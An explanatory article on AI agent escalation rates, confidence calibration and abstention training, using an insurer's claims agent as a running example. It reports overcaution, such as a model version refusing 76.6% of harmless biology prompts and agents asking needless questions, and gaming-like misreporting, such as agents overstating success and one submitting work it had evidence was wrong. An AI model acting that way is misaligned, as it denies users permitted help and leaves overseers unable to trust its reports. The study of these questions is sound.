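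The kind of model matters too. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods that put a range around a numerical prediction, meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. On five datasets, the severe test used cases entirely beyond the training data, such as concrete older than any in that data. In this test, the 11 methods that always give a finite range captured the true value only 46% of the time on average.

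Some of these methods showed no sign of trouble. In one task, models predicted how much heating a building needs. The training buildings had windows equal to at most 25% of their floor area, and the test buildings had 40%. Models based on decision trees treat a value beyond their training data like the nearest value they learned, so they gave the test buildings the prediction and range they had learned for 25%. These ranges contained the true value 2–4% of the time but were no wider than before, so a system that escalates when the range is wide would not have escalated these cases.

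Other methods reacted too strongly to be of much use. On ship data, one method with its default settings gave ranges twice as wide as the full spread of values in the dataset, so a system using those ranges would have escalated everything.

The twelfth method gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, and gives no answer when there are too few of them to support a finite range.

| Data | Abstained, no shift | Abstained, mild shift | Abstained, severe shift | What the severe shift changed |
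|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0% | 0% | 95% | Temperatures above the training range |
| Concrete strength | 1% | 26% | 97% | Ages above the training range |
| Yacht resistance | 31% | 76% | 100% | Speeds above the training range |
| Remaining engine life | 0% | 1% | 37% | A new type of fault, with similar sensor readings |
| Air pollution | 0% | 0% | 68% | Winter, when the same readings meant something different |

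The method abstained on an average of 98% of cases across the five datasets where inputs went beyond the training range. It abstained much less often when the inputs looked familiar but their meaning had changed. On the engine and pollution cases it did answer, its ranges still contained the true value 97% and 95% of the time. But the method isn't guaranteed to do this well, because reweighting past cases can't correct for a change in what the readings mean.

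Even without any shift, the method abstained on 31% of cases in the yacht row because it had so few past cases to work with. An operator who divides a small stock of checked claims among many case types could see escalations rise for the same reason.

The size of the rise also depends on which confidence signal the system uses. Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, trained models to predict a number, put a range around it and decide whether to answer. They compared this learned decision, or gate, with a simple rule that abstains when the range is wide. For each of 18 datasets, they found the input variable that best tracked the model's errors and treated cases in the top fifth of its values as shifted. They kept each threshold at the level that accepted 70% of all cases.

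Abstention on the shifted cases rose by a median of 19.3 percentage points with the learned gate and 4.6 points with the width rule. The gate reacted more strongly on 15 of the 18 datasets. On three of them, it abstained on 73–96% of the shifted cases, while the width rule's rate changed by less than 30 points and sometimes fell. On two others, both methods abstained less on the supposedly shifted cases, which seem to have been easier.

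These results are weaker evidence about truly unfamiliar cases. Rubi and Katz chose the shifted group knowing where the model made mistakes, and the models had seen similar cases in training, so the shift was closer to a change in the mix of cases than to the arrival of a new kind. But the comparison shows that the same shift can produce a rise of five points under one signal and 19 under another, so an operator can't infer the size of a shift from the size of the rise.

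### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Rejecting unfamiliar inputs has its own drawbacks, as Google found when it tested a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied the system's use in 11 Thai clinics. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, and the system either graded each photo or rejected it as ungradable. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 photos, or 21%.

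Much of the trouble came from conditions in the clinics. Good photos of the back of the eye need a dark room, and most of the clinics had no dedicated room that staff could darken. The system rejected photos with some blur or a dark area, including some that nurses thought they could read. After a rejection, the patient might need another photo or a referral to a specialist elsewhere, possibly a long trip away.

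The system responded to unfamiliar inputs as its designers intended, since rejecting poor photos reduces the risk of a wrong diagnosis. But the 21% it rejected included both photos that nobody could have read and photos that a person could have graded on the spot. The rejection rate also doesn't measure how accurate the system was on the photos it accepted. The clinics would have needed experts to grade a sample of the rejected photos to judge whether the standard was too strict, and a sample of the accepted ones to judge whether it was strict enough.

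### Telling the explanations apart

An operator should first check whether the inputs have changed, without relying on the agent's confidence. One way is to remove dates, claim numbers and other details that reveal the month but are irrelevant to the case, then train a simple classifier to predict whether a claim came from last month or this month. The operator then tests it on equal numbers of claims from each month that it hasn't seen. If it is right about half the time, it has found no difference. If it is right 80% of the time, the claims have changed, and the ones it classifies most confidently will show how.

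Reviewers should next check whether a given confidence score still corresponds to the same accuracy. Suppose they check 200 claims with scores above 0.90 and find that the agent was right on 88%, compared with 97% in an earlier sample of the same size. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. The agent has become overconfident on the new mix of claims, regardless of how its escalation rate has changed. Reviewers should also check some escalated claims, comparing the answers the agent would have given with the right ones, to see whether it now escalates claims it could have settled.

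The same audit can test an ATC estimate. If ATC predicts an error rate of 16% but a random sample of 300 from all claims contains 66 errors, or 22%, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors. The shift has probably produced confident mistakes.

Policy changes need a separate check because they can change the right decision even when the inputs are identical. The insurer can take 300 old claims with known right decisions and ask reviewers to decide them again under today's rules. If nine decisions change, about 3% of the old right answers are now wrong. This check won't reveal changes outside the insurer's rules, such as fraudsters learning to imitate genuine claims, so it doesn't replace an audit of recent cases.

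| Escalation rate | Have the inputs changed? | Error rate on the claims the agent keeps | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Yes | Steady | The agent is handing over the harder claims, or being too cautious about claims it could settle |
| Rises | Yes | Rises | Confidence has fallen, but not by enough |
| Flat | Yes | Steady | The claims look different but are no harder |
| Flat | Yes | Rises | The agent is overconfident about the new claims |
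| Flat | No | Rises | The right decisions have changed |
| Falls | Yes | Steady or falls | The new claims are easier |
| Falls | Yes | Rises | The agent is more confident about claims it gets wrong more often |

Precision separates the two explanations in the top row. If most of the additional escalations needed a person, the claims are harder, and if few did, the agent is being too cautious. Several rows can apply at once, so the insurer should run the checks separately for each large type of claim. For example, a storm might make roof claims harder in the same month that a new policy changes the right decision on basements.

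## When the agent's confidence is wrong

An agent can also misjudge familiar claims, and a new model, prompt or reasoning setting can suddenly change its confidence. How much an error in confidence matters depends on how large it is near the escalation threshold and on where that threshold should be.

### Setting the threshold from costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the best threshold from two costs. If the agent escalates, the operator pays for a review. If the agent decides alone and has a probability p of being right, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. Escalating is cheaper when

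cost of review < (1 − p) × cost of error

so the best threshold is

t* = 1 − (cost of review / cost of error)

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $50, t* is 0.90. The claims agent's threshold of 0.80 would be right if an error cost five times as much as a review.

Suppose the agent overstates its chance of being right by 0.05. It then escalates only when its true chance, p, is below 0.85 instead of 0.90. If p is 0.86 for a claim, the agent estimates 0.91 and keeps the claim. The expected cost is 0.14 × $50 = $7, which is $2 more than a review. An agent that understates its chance by 0.05 also wastes money. If p is 0.94, it estimates 0.89 and escalates, spending $5 on a review to avoid an expected loss of $3.

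The effect on the escalation rate depends on how many claims score near the threshold. In the ordinary week described earlier, 500 of the 10,000 claims scored between 0.70 and 0.80. If those scores were evenly spread, adding 0.05 to every score would cut the rate from 12% to 9.5%.

Real confidence scores often cluster on a few values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) compared ways of training models to report confidence. On mathematics problems, two methods that had the model state a number produced so few distinct values that an operator had only 15 or 22 thresholds to choose from. If 6% of claims score exactly 0.80 and a new version scores them 0.75, which puts them below the threshold, the escalation rate jumps by six points.

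The formula also assumes that reviewers are always right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more general rule, which is to hand over a case when the agent's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. If reviewers get 4% of the insurer's claims wrong, escalating costs $5 + 0.04 × $50 = $7, and the best threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.86.

### Eight models and their implicit thresholds

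DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models that had no explicit threshold and decided whether to escalate. The tests used five sets of recorded human decisions. In four, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. The fifth, about whom a self-driving car should save, was a secondary check because agents rarely face such dilemmas.

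Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a scenario and a hint, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700, then made a prediction and gave a one-sentence reason. In the second, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers ran 250 scenarios for each condition, or 50 when the model reasoned at length.

Every model escalated less as the hint became more accurate, but some escalated far more than others. A line fitted to each model's results gave its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

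| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A model with a threshold over 100% would, according to the fitted line, escalate most cases even if the hint were always right. Model size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalates much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

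The researchers then removed the hint to estimate how accurate each model believed itself to be. If a model escalated 30% of loan cases without a hint, and also 30% when the hint was 85% accurate, they inferred that it believed it was 85% accurate. They found overconfidence this way in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. The method is indirect, and a model may not respond to its own doubts as it would to a stated percentage.

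Confidence and escalation threshold were largely independent. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy, at 97%, but still escalated readily. A low escalation rate can therefore come from overconfidence or from a threshold that lets the agent act despite doubt, and an operator would need to correct each cause differently.

To test whether an operator can simply tell a model how bad errors are, the researchers added a sentence saying that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. This makes 75% the best confidence threshold for answering. They counted how often each model made the choice that this threshold implies.

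| Setting | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen the costs helped little unless it could also reason at length. Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but Qwen also escalated less, so it acted on too many doubtful cases.

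Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint, calculated the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of escalating. The trained model then made the right choice 98–100% of the time, even on the film data, which it had never trained on. But it had not learned to estimate the accuracy itself. Without the hint, it made up a figure, usually 75–85%, and was right only about 84% of the time. This fell to 48–68% at a cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most.

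### New versions, prompts and reasoning settings

Even an upgrade within one product line can change the escalation rate on the same cases, though it may not. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 141 biology prompts to three successive versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but version 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless prompts, up from 32.9%. It was no safer on the dual-use prompts, since the earlier version already refused all of them. Refusing is different from escalating, but an operator who counted refusals would have seen a similar jump.

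*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that the model version affected verdicts more than the wording of the prompt did. Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 judged the same 24 research papers, and the share they accepted differed by 43 to 79 percentage points, depending on the prompt. Changing the prompt moved any one model's share by at most 25 points.

Elsewhere, the wording has had large effects. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. The results below show how often GPT-5.4 mini did so.

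| Prompt | Left the fixed code alone |
|---|---|
| The bug report only | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, then fix it | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, then fix it or make no change | 88.5% |

The last prompt's apparent improvement came mostly from making the agent more reluctant to act, whether or not action was needed. When the researchers also tried it on 150 bugs with a faulty or incomplete fix, where the code still needed work, the share of cases in which GPT-5.4 mini wrongly did nothing rose from about 77% to 94%. An escalation prompt could similarly raise both recall and needless escalations.

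The same instruction can also affect models differently. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that the available documents couldn't answer. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 24% of them on average, 32% when the prompt told them to decline if necessary, and 84% when the search tool reported that it had no answer. The prompt was more effective than the tool's message for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which declined 1.4% of the questions with neither, 17.3% with the prompt and 3.2% with the tool's message. An operator who relied on the tool's message and switched from the first group of models to the second would see the agent almost stop declining such questions.

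More reasoning does not consistently help. Gloaguen and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to how often GPT-5.4 mini left code alone when it was already fixed. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), extra reasoning led models to give wider ranges for their estimates but did not improve calibration on average. *QuantSightBench* (2026) found that it generally improved calibration on forecasting questions, although GPT-5.1 gained little. An operator should treat an agent with a new reasoning setting as a new version and test it again.

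### Overconfidence on long tasks

Agents that work through many steps are often badly overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 software tasks. A second copy of each model then reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Average predicted success |
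|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |

The timing of the question also affected the estimates. When the second copy of Opus 4.5 judged unfinished work, its average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three-quarters. Confidence fell about as much on tasks the agent completed correctly as on those it failed, so the decline doesn't show growing awareness of failure. If an operator used these estimates to decide when to escalate, the escalation rate would depend heavily on when the system asked for them.

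Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs first made it less overconfident. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered confidence estimates by about 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones. With a fixed escalation threshold, the agent would escalate more often but be no better at identifying the tasks it would fail. For the other two models, estimates fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

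Later tests found overconfidence in other models. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before they started. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13–15 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38–41. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks.

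*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied five models on difficult research questions that took many web searches. Halfway through, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but they succeeded only 31% of the time. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%. Final confidence also separated successes from failures much better. Given one successful and one failed attempt, final confidence was higher for the successful one 85% of the time, compared with at most 60% for confidence at the halfway point. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

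The researchers attribute this to agents changing direction. An agent may be confident about a line of search that it later abandons, or doubtful just before it finds a better one. On the hardest English-language questions, 87% of attempts included at least one such change. Confidence halfway through was more informative on command-line tasks, where agents changed direction less.

The table shows how well low confidence identified attempts that would fail. The last column is a rough estimate of how many attempts the agent would escalate, calculated from the earlier relationship E = pR / precision with an average failure rate of 62%.

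| When the system checks confidence | Threshold | Recall | Precision | Estimated escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 0.8 | 62% | 68% | 57% |
| Halfway | 0.9 | 96% | 64% | 93% |
| At the end | 0.8 | 46% | 95% | 30% |
| At the end | 0.9 | 76% | 88% | 54% |

At a threshold of 0.8, moving the check from the halfway point to the end would roughly halve the rate. Precision would improve greatly, but recall would fall. Waiting is also an option only if the agent hasn't already done something irreversible, such as sending a payment.

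### Training confidence on outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to correct overconfidence by training. The agent, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, carried out household tasks in a text-based game and stated its confidence at every step. Part of its reward was

1 − (c − Y)²

where c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. The agent earns the most on average by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, a confidence of 0.2 earns an average of 0.84 and a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.35.

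Before training, the average gap between the agent's confidence and its success was 0.42. Four versions of the training reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agent still completed about 20% of its tasks, but its average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. If the agent escalated whenever its confidence was below a fixed threshold of, say, 0.3, escalations would probably rise sharply even though it had become no worse at the work.

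Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. An agent that always stated the average success rate would have almost no calibration error, but its confidence wouldn't help it choose which cases to escalate. Hathidara therefore also measured whether the agent succeeded more often when it was more confident. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second game, it did get better at telling attempts apart during the first few steps.

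### Knowing when to ask

Low confidence is useful only if the agent notices what it doesn't know and then asks about it. Trinh and colleagues designed HiL-Bench to test both. It has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, with 1,131 "blockers". A blocker is a detail that is missing, ambiguous or contradictory, such as what "quick" means in a request to count "quick pit stops".

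The agent can't resolve a blocker by guessing or searching, and it usually has to start work before it discovers one. A language model plays the human, answering questions that target a blocker and replying to any others that they are irrelevant. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not explore the data, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

The benchmark combines precision (relevant questions) and recall (blockers resolved) into a score called Ask-F1:

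Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asked 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers would have 80% recall but 8% precision, and would score only 14.5%.

| Model | Database recall | Database precision | Questions per database task | Software recall | Software precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 1.0 | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 1.7 | 27% | 52% |
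| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 69% | 3.0 | 55% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 6.6 | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 4.5 | 35% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63% | 43% | 5.8 | 35% | 27% |

The question counts for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are estimates, calculated by dividing the number of resolved blockers by precision. The same calculation reproduces the published counts for the other four models.

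In two of the upgrades in this table, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the agent asked about 1.3 more questions per database task. GPT-5.5 resolved more than twice as many blockers as GPT-5.4, but Opus 4.7 resolved hardly any more than Opus 4.6, so most of its extra questions were needless.

An agent that notices a problem doesn't always ask for help. The researchers examined cases in which Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or invented information on the database tasks. In 8 of 20 such failures, it submitted its work despite clear evidence that the result was wrong, even though it could have asked for help.

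Newer models do much better on Trinh and colleagues' leaderboard, where an agent must resolve every blocker in a task to pass it. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3%, compared with 4.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex. An operator who upgraded from GPT-5.3-Codex to either newer model should expect many more questions on unclear tasks, and most of the additional questions would probably be welcome.

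Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and its final reward was the share of blockers it had resolved. Its precision, recall and pass rate all rose on tasks it hadn't seen. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This suggests the model learned something general about when to ask, although each test set had only 30 tasks.

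The size of these rewards also sets a threshold for asking. If we ignore the final reward, a question with probability q of being relevant is worth asking when 0.3q exceeds 0.1(1 − q), or when q is above 25%. Raising the penalty to 0.3 would raise the threshold to 50% and probably make the agent ask less often.

### Testing confidence against outcomes

An operator can check whether confidence explains a change in the escalation rate by comparing the agent's confidence scores with its results. The insurer could take 2,000 past claims whose correct decisions are known, drawn at random from all claims, including those the agent escalated. Both versions of the agent decide every claim and give a confidence score. The insurer then groups the claims by score and calculates how often each version was right in each group.

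| Score | Old version: claims | Old version: right | New version: claims | New version: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 140 | 60% | 60 | 55% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 100 | 75% | 100 | 65% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 200 | 85% | 240 | 75% |
| 0.90 or above | 1,560 | 96% | 1,600 | 97% |

Both versions are right on about 91% of all claims, but at a threshold of 0.80 the escalation rate falls from 12% with the old version to 8% with the new one. The new version is overconfident just above the threshold, where it does not escalate. It is right on only 75% of claims that score between 0.80 and 0.90, about 10 percentage points less than those scores imply. With 240 claims in that band, the standard error is 2.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

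If a review costs $10 and an error costs $50, the new version saves the insurer $800 by escalating 80 fewer claims. It also makes 16 more mistakes on the claims it keeps, which cost $800 and cancel the savings.

A common summary measure, expected calibration error, could make this problem look trivial. It averages the gap between average score and accuracy in each band, weighted by the band's share of claims. If the new version's average scores in the four bands are 0.62, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.96, the error is only 2.7 percentage points, because most claims score above 0.90, where the agent is well calibrated. An operator should check the bands near the threshold as well as the overall figure.

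*RADE* (2026) suggests another simple check, which is to measure the share of cases in a fixed test set where the new version chooses a different outcome, such as answering instead of escalating. In the replay of 1,000 claims described earlier, the escalation rate fell by 2.5 percentage points, but the outcome changed for 4.5% of claims. This measure catches changes in both directions but misses cases where both versions answer but give different answers.

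*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of labelled examples whenever the provider, model version or settings change. Some changes are hard to see from outside, such as a provider running the same model at lower numerical precision. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) studied models that grade other models' work, and found that the share of verdicts that changed was 12 to 35 percentage points higher when switching versions than when rerunning the same version.

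### Why recalibration moves the rate

Recalibration replaces each raw score with the accuracy that the test found for it. In the insurer's case, claims that the new version scores between 0.80 and 0.90 would receive a score of 0.75. They now fall below the threshold, and the escalation rate rises from 8% to 20%. (A finer adjustment would keep the claims near the top of that band if the agent is right on at least 80% of them.)

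| | Escalation rate | Errors on claims the agent keeps | Total cost per 2,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 12% | 92 | $7,000 |
| New version | 8% | 108 | $7,000 |
| New version, recalibrated | 20% | 48 | $6,400 |

Recalibrating the agent would look more alarming on a chart of the escalation rate than the miscalibration it corrects. The operator should therefore record the date of any recalibration and store both the raw and adjusted confidence scores.

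Recalibration usually can't make the agent better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because it leaves the cases ranked in the same order of confidence. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) tested this on difficult science questions, using a confidence score based on the probabilities the model gave to the words in its last step. A standard recalibration method cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.14, but the chance of a right answer scoring higher than a wrong one stayed at about 61%.

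Calibration can make an agent almost useless for working alone if its confidence poorly distinguishes the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates until the average error was only 0.01, but its confidence had barely separated successes from failures. Since it succeeded on 35% of tasks, most of its recalibrated scores would have to be near 0.35. If it escalated every task scoring below 0.90, it would escalate nearly everything. It would be right to do so, and only a better ranking of tasks by their chance of success could safely lower the rate.

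An operator may prefer to limit the error rate directly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tries 101 thresholds from 0 to 1 on labelled cases and, for each, calculates a cautious upper bound on the error rate among the answers the model would keep. It then picks the threshold that keeps the most answers with an upper bound within the operator's limit. Suppose the insurer will accept errors on 5% of the claims the agent keeps. At a raw threshold of 0.90, the new version makes 48 errors on 1,600 claims, or 3%, with an upper bound of about 4.7%, so this threshold qualifies. At 0.80, the measured error rate is already 5.9%, which exceeds the limit. The guarantee holds only while new claims resemble the labelled ones.

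### When averages hide opposite errors

An agent can be well calibrated overall and still be miscalibrated on every type of case. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about academic citations. If the errors cancel, a test that mixes both kinds of question won't show either error.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%. But its estimate was 38 percentage points too low in one group of loan decisions and 27 points too high in one group of Wikipedia comments. If an operator used it for both jobs, it might escalate loans it could have decided and keep comments it was likely to misjudge.

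Suppose the insurer's agent gives 1,000 claims a confidence score of about 0.85. Half are for burst pipes, where the agent is right 95% of the time, and half are for theft, where it is right 75% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 85%, so the scores look perfect. With a threshold of 0.80, the agent keeps all 1,000 claims, although it should hand over the theft claims because its accuracy on them is below 80%.

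A change in the mix of claims would then look like a change in calibration. If thefts grew from half of these claims to 80%, accuracy at a score of 0.85 would fall to 79%, even though the agent handled each type as before. The escalation rate wouldn't change, because the scores would be the same.

The remedy is to check calibration separately for each type of case, which is the aim of multicalibration. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) points out that grouping cases by score alone hides differences in how likely the agent is to be right on cases with the same score. Types that are too broad can still hide such differences, as in the mix decomposition. Checking each type also takes many more labelled cases. With ten types of claim, five score bands and 100 claims in each combination, the insurer would need 5,000 labels. Checking only the bands just above and below the threshold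 would take 2,000.

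## When training or business incentives discourage escalation

An agent may accurately judge how likely it is to be right and still keep claims it should hand over, because its training rewarded it for finishing them alone. The people who run it may also want a low escalation rate, for example to meet a target for claims settled without staff. Either incentive can lower the rate even if the claims are no easier and the agent is no better at handling them.

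### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right earns an average of p points by answering and none by abstaining, so guessing never lowers its expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models state falsehoods confidently partly because developers optimize them for tests like this. In the paper's comparison, a model that always guesses scores higher than a similar one that admits when it is unsure, even though the guessing model makes more mistakes.

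A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering is worthwhile only when

p − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L / (1 + L)

To make abstaining the better choice whenever confidence is below t, the tester therefore sets

L = t / (1 − t)

Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% need penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. The 9-point penalty matches the insurer's costs when a review costs $5 and an error costs $50. Compared with escalating, a right decision by the agent saves $5 and a wrong one loses $45, nine times as much.

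Few tests include such a penalty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. An operator who picks the model with the highest accuracy may therefore get the one that escalates less.

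The researchers also tested whether this kind of grading would discourage developers from adopting a safeguard. Four models answered each question twice and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. When the questions stated a penalty for errors and the grading applied it, the safeguard raised every model's score.

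Models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they still answered too often. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to decline every question.

### How reinforcement learning changes abstention

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If only correct answers earn a reward, training gives the model no incentive to keep saying "I don't know". In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models this way on competition mathematics. They found that the training could cut refusal rates on unanswerable questions by more than 80%, even though the prompts told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

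The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that lacked essential information or contradicted themselves, and rewarded the models for declining to answer them. The table shows how often each model declined unanswerable word problems from a separate test.

| Model | Declined after standard training | Declined after training with 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
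| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% |

For three of the models, a modest change in the training data largely restored the behaviour. The change lowered accuracy by at most 5 percentage points on four of the five sets of solvable problems, and by 3 to 10 points on the fifth, which had only 40 problems.

A model can also notice that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) studied models trained to reason at length before answering. On unanswerable questions, the models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information. They then kept reasoning, and they abstained correctly less often than they answered solvable questions correctly.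 This gap was smaller in versions of the same models without the reasoning training.

The researchers trained several models with a reward that penalized any reasoning after the model had settled whether information was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. An operator who installed such a model would see it escalate more incomplete claims, and most of the increase would be welcome.

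### Rewarding abstention

Developers can also reward "I don't know" directly, but the results are very sensitive to the size of the reward. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point, and abstaining earned r points. Answering therefore scores more on average than abstaining when p, the probability of being right, is above (1 + r)/2. The break-even column below shows this threshold.

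| r | Break-even confidence | Granite 2B: abstained | Granite 2B: right | Qwen 4B: abstained | Qwen 4B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49% | 0% | 61% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 46% | 6.5% | 60% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 15% | 16% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 0% | 41% | 48% |

Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right and Qwen got 67.5%. Granite's abstentions jumped when the break-even point rose above its usual accuracy, which may be why the same reward affected the two models differently. Granite kept some of its better answers, since at r = 0 it was right on about 71% of the questions it still answered. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

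The model's initial behavior mattered as much as the reward. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, and it never did after training with r = −0.25, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen a response that the model doesn't try. The researchers then trained it on examples that gave "I don't know" as the answer to problems it had got wrong. After that, the same reward led it to abstain 81% of the time.

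*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a theoretically correct penalty can make a model stop answering altogether. Suppose a model loses 4 points for each error and correctly answers 95% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each.

| Policy | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −1.125 |
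| Answer nothing | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.375 |

The best policy is to answer only the easy questions. But if the same part of the model decides whether to answer both kinds, losses on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones. If a is the model's probability of answering, the reward and the standard training term that keeps a model close to its original version both affect that decision in proportion to a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when a is 50% but about 0.001 when a is 0.1%, so a model that almost never answers gets almost no signal that its answers would have been right.

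Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering across 500 trivia questions fell from 100% to under 1%, although it still got 94–97% right when forced to answer. When the researchers removed the reward signal only from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger model collapsed just as quickly and didn't start answering again for about 6,000 steps. The average reward rises towards zero during a collapse, so a developer watching only that number would think training was going well.

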